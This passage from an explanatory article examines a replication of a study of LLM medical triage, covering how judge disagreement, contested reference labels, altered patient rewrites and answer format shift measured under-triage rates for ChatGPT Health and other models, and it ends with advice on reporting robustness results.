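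The two judges also disagreed with each other. The table of formats averages their labels, but the paper gives enough detail to separate them for free-text answers to the original wording. One judge's labels give an under-triage rate of 46% (11 of 24 answers), and the other's give 25% (6 of 24). Both judged the same answers, so the whole gap comes from scoring. Most of it comes from DKA without test results, where the first judge counted one of the six answers as emergency advice and the second counted five.

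The other comparisons can't isolate the effect of scoring as cleanly, because the model writes a new answer for each format and the advice itself may change along with the score. Fraile Navarro's team acknowledge this.

### Disagreement about the correct answer

The asthma patient is 36 and has been wheezing for 12 hours. He has used his rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief, but he can still speak in full sentences. The version with test results adds that he can blow out air at only 62% of his personal best and that his blood carbon dioxide is slightly raised. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider this a sign that his breathing is about to fail, and their reference label is D.

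A physician on the replication team did not consider D the only defensible label. That is one doctor's opinion against those of three who worked from guidelines and agreed closely. The original label seems well supported when the carbon dioxide result is included. It is much more debatable in the version without test results, because the researchers removed the strongest sign of danger but kept the label.

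The under-triage rates depend heavily on this one label. If both C and D counted as correct for the asthma vignette without test results, ChatGPT Health's rate would fall from 52% to 28% (18 of 64). The rate for the six other models with the original prompt would fall from 17% to zero, because all eight of their under-triaged answers were for that vignette.

The physician also reviewed a small sample of free-text answers, deliberately weighted towards hard ones. On each of the 15 most contested answers, the physician agreed with at least one judge about what the model had recommended. But the physician's own view of the right advice matched the original reference label in only 6. In this sample, there was more disagreement about the reference labels than about what the answers meant.

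Labels also affect scores in other triage tests. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 matched the exact reference level in 77% of its answers, and 89% were at a level the researchers had accepted in advance. Counting any accepted level as correct raised all three models' scores by 11 or 12 percentage points but didn't change their ranking.

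### Rewrites that changed the case

The patient-style messages were another source of error. A second physician on the replication team, who hadn't seen any model's answers, compared all 60 rewrites with the originals and found that 8 had changed the case or its urgency. Four softened signs of urgency, two weakened the link in time between the symptoms and the test results, one changed the narrator to a relative, and one added the words "I don't have labs".

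One of the eight was the DKA vignette with test results, which makes up a quarter of the emergency set. The team replaced all eight, and the figures in the table of formats come from the corrected versions. The study of small open models used the earlier rewrites, so some of its reference labels may be wrong for the messages the models received. This affects its comparison of answer formats less, because both formats used the same messages.

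### Limits of the replication

Fraile Navarro's team did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. According to the original researchers' log, ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, and several of the six models in the replication are probably more capable. The gap between 52% and 17% could come from the different models as much as from the different test. The comparisons between formats are better evidence of the test's effect because the same six models answered in each format.

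The team also ran only one of the 16 variants of each vignette. In the original data, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four unaltered emergencies, or 25%. The team considers this the fairest comparison with its own 17%. But a single answer per vignette is unreliable. For asthma without test results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 15 of the 16 variants, all except the unaltered one.

The missing variants can matter for other models too. In a smaller experiment, the same team ran all 16 variants of the asthma and DKA vignettes without test results on two models. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 16 responses when the vignette had no misleading remark, but in only 3 of 16 when it had one. A test without these remarks would miss most of that model's failures.

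The replication's figures of 17%, 35%, 50% and 21% all come from the same four vignettes about two illnesses, so they aren't enough to establish how often any model under-triages emergencies in general. The original study has the same weakness.

### What survives of each claim

The claim that ChatGPT Health under-triages 52% of emergencies is not supported as a general rate, but some of the failures behind it were real. In 5 of 16 responses, ChatGPT Health advised a patient whose test results showed DKA to see a doctor within 24–48 hours. Nobody in the dispute contests that this patient needed emergency care, and the six other models recommended it every time in all four formats. We can't tell whether ChatGPT Health would have done better in free text.

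A second finding doesn't depend on the letters. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether ChatGPT Health showed a banner with a crisis line when a patient described suicidal thoughts. For one patient, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only symptoms, and in none when it also included normal lab results. Normal lab results don't make such a patient safer, so this is a clear failure of an invariance test. For another patient, the banner appeared more often with test results (16 of 16 responses) than without them (7 of 16). The replication didn't examine the banner.

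There is good evidence that the answer format and the scoring can greatly change a measured under-triage rate, but no one has tested whether the format caused ChatGPT Health's failures.

It is also unclear whether realistic use would be safer or less safe than the test. Pulse, a British publication for health professionals, reports OpenAI's response that the study didn't reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health and that the company continually updates the model. The first point is fair, but *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes a randomised trial in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but did far worse when members of the public supplied the information. Some of them left out details or misunderstood its replies.

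Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the replication. Before their own paper was published, a reviewer had suggested letting the model answer freely. They replied that fixed letters make the scoring reproducible and less open to interpretation, and they listed the forced choice as a limitation. The judges' rates of 46% and 25% for the same answers suggest that the researchers' concern about subjective scoring was justified. But they also confirmed that they had tried no other prompts, so their paper can't show how much the letters affected the result.

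### Reporting how far the result moves

Even when models take the same test, a change of prompt can reorder them. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on 78 unaltered vignettes from the original study's extended set, then repeated the test with a stricter prompt that limited the explanation to two or three sentences.

| Model | Original prompt | Stricter prompt |
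| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 9B | 79.5% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.1% | 70.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.0% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 50.0% | 29.5% |

Mistral was 14 points behind Qwen with the original prompt and 4 points ahead with the stricter one. The ranking of stronger models can also reverse. On the replication's patient-style messages, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 74% in free text and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81%. When the team told the models to reason like a frontline clinician and choose one of four levels of care, GPT-5.3 Instant rose to 90% and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell to 67%, though the team ran this version only once.

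Testers should therefore report how much a robustness result depends on wording, answer format and scoring. Scoring is the easiest to check because it needs no new answers. The tester can rescore the saved answers with a second judge, or accept a neighbouring level where clinicians disagree, and report both the original and rescored results. To check wording and answer format, the tester needs to run the same cases again, changing one thing at a time, and compare any difference with how much the results vary between runs when nothing is changed.

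An earlier study, *Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage*, combined nine prompts written by doctors with 391 simulated patients and repeated every combination ten times. The resulting 35,190 answers let the researchers separate the variation between repeats of one prompt from the variation between prompts.

Few hospitals could afford to have clinicians check tens of thousands of free-text answers, but they could run a smaller free-text test on the dangerous cases, where the format changed the replication's results most. The main figure should come from the format closest to actual use. For software that sorts callers into four queues, that is a forced choice. For a chatbot, it is a conversation in which the patient can answer questions, scored on a scale that includes same-day care.
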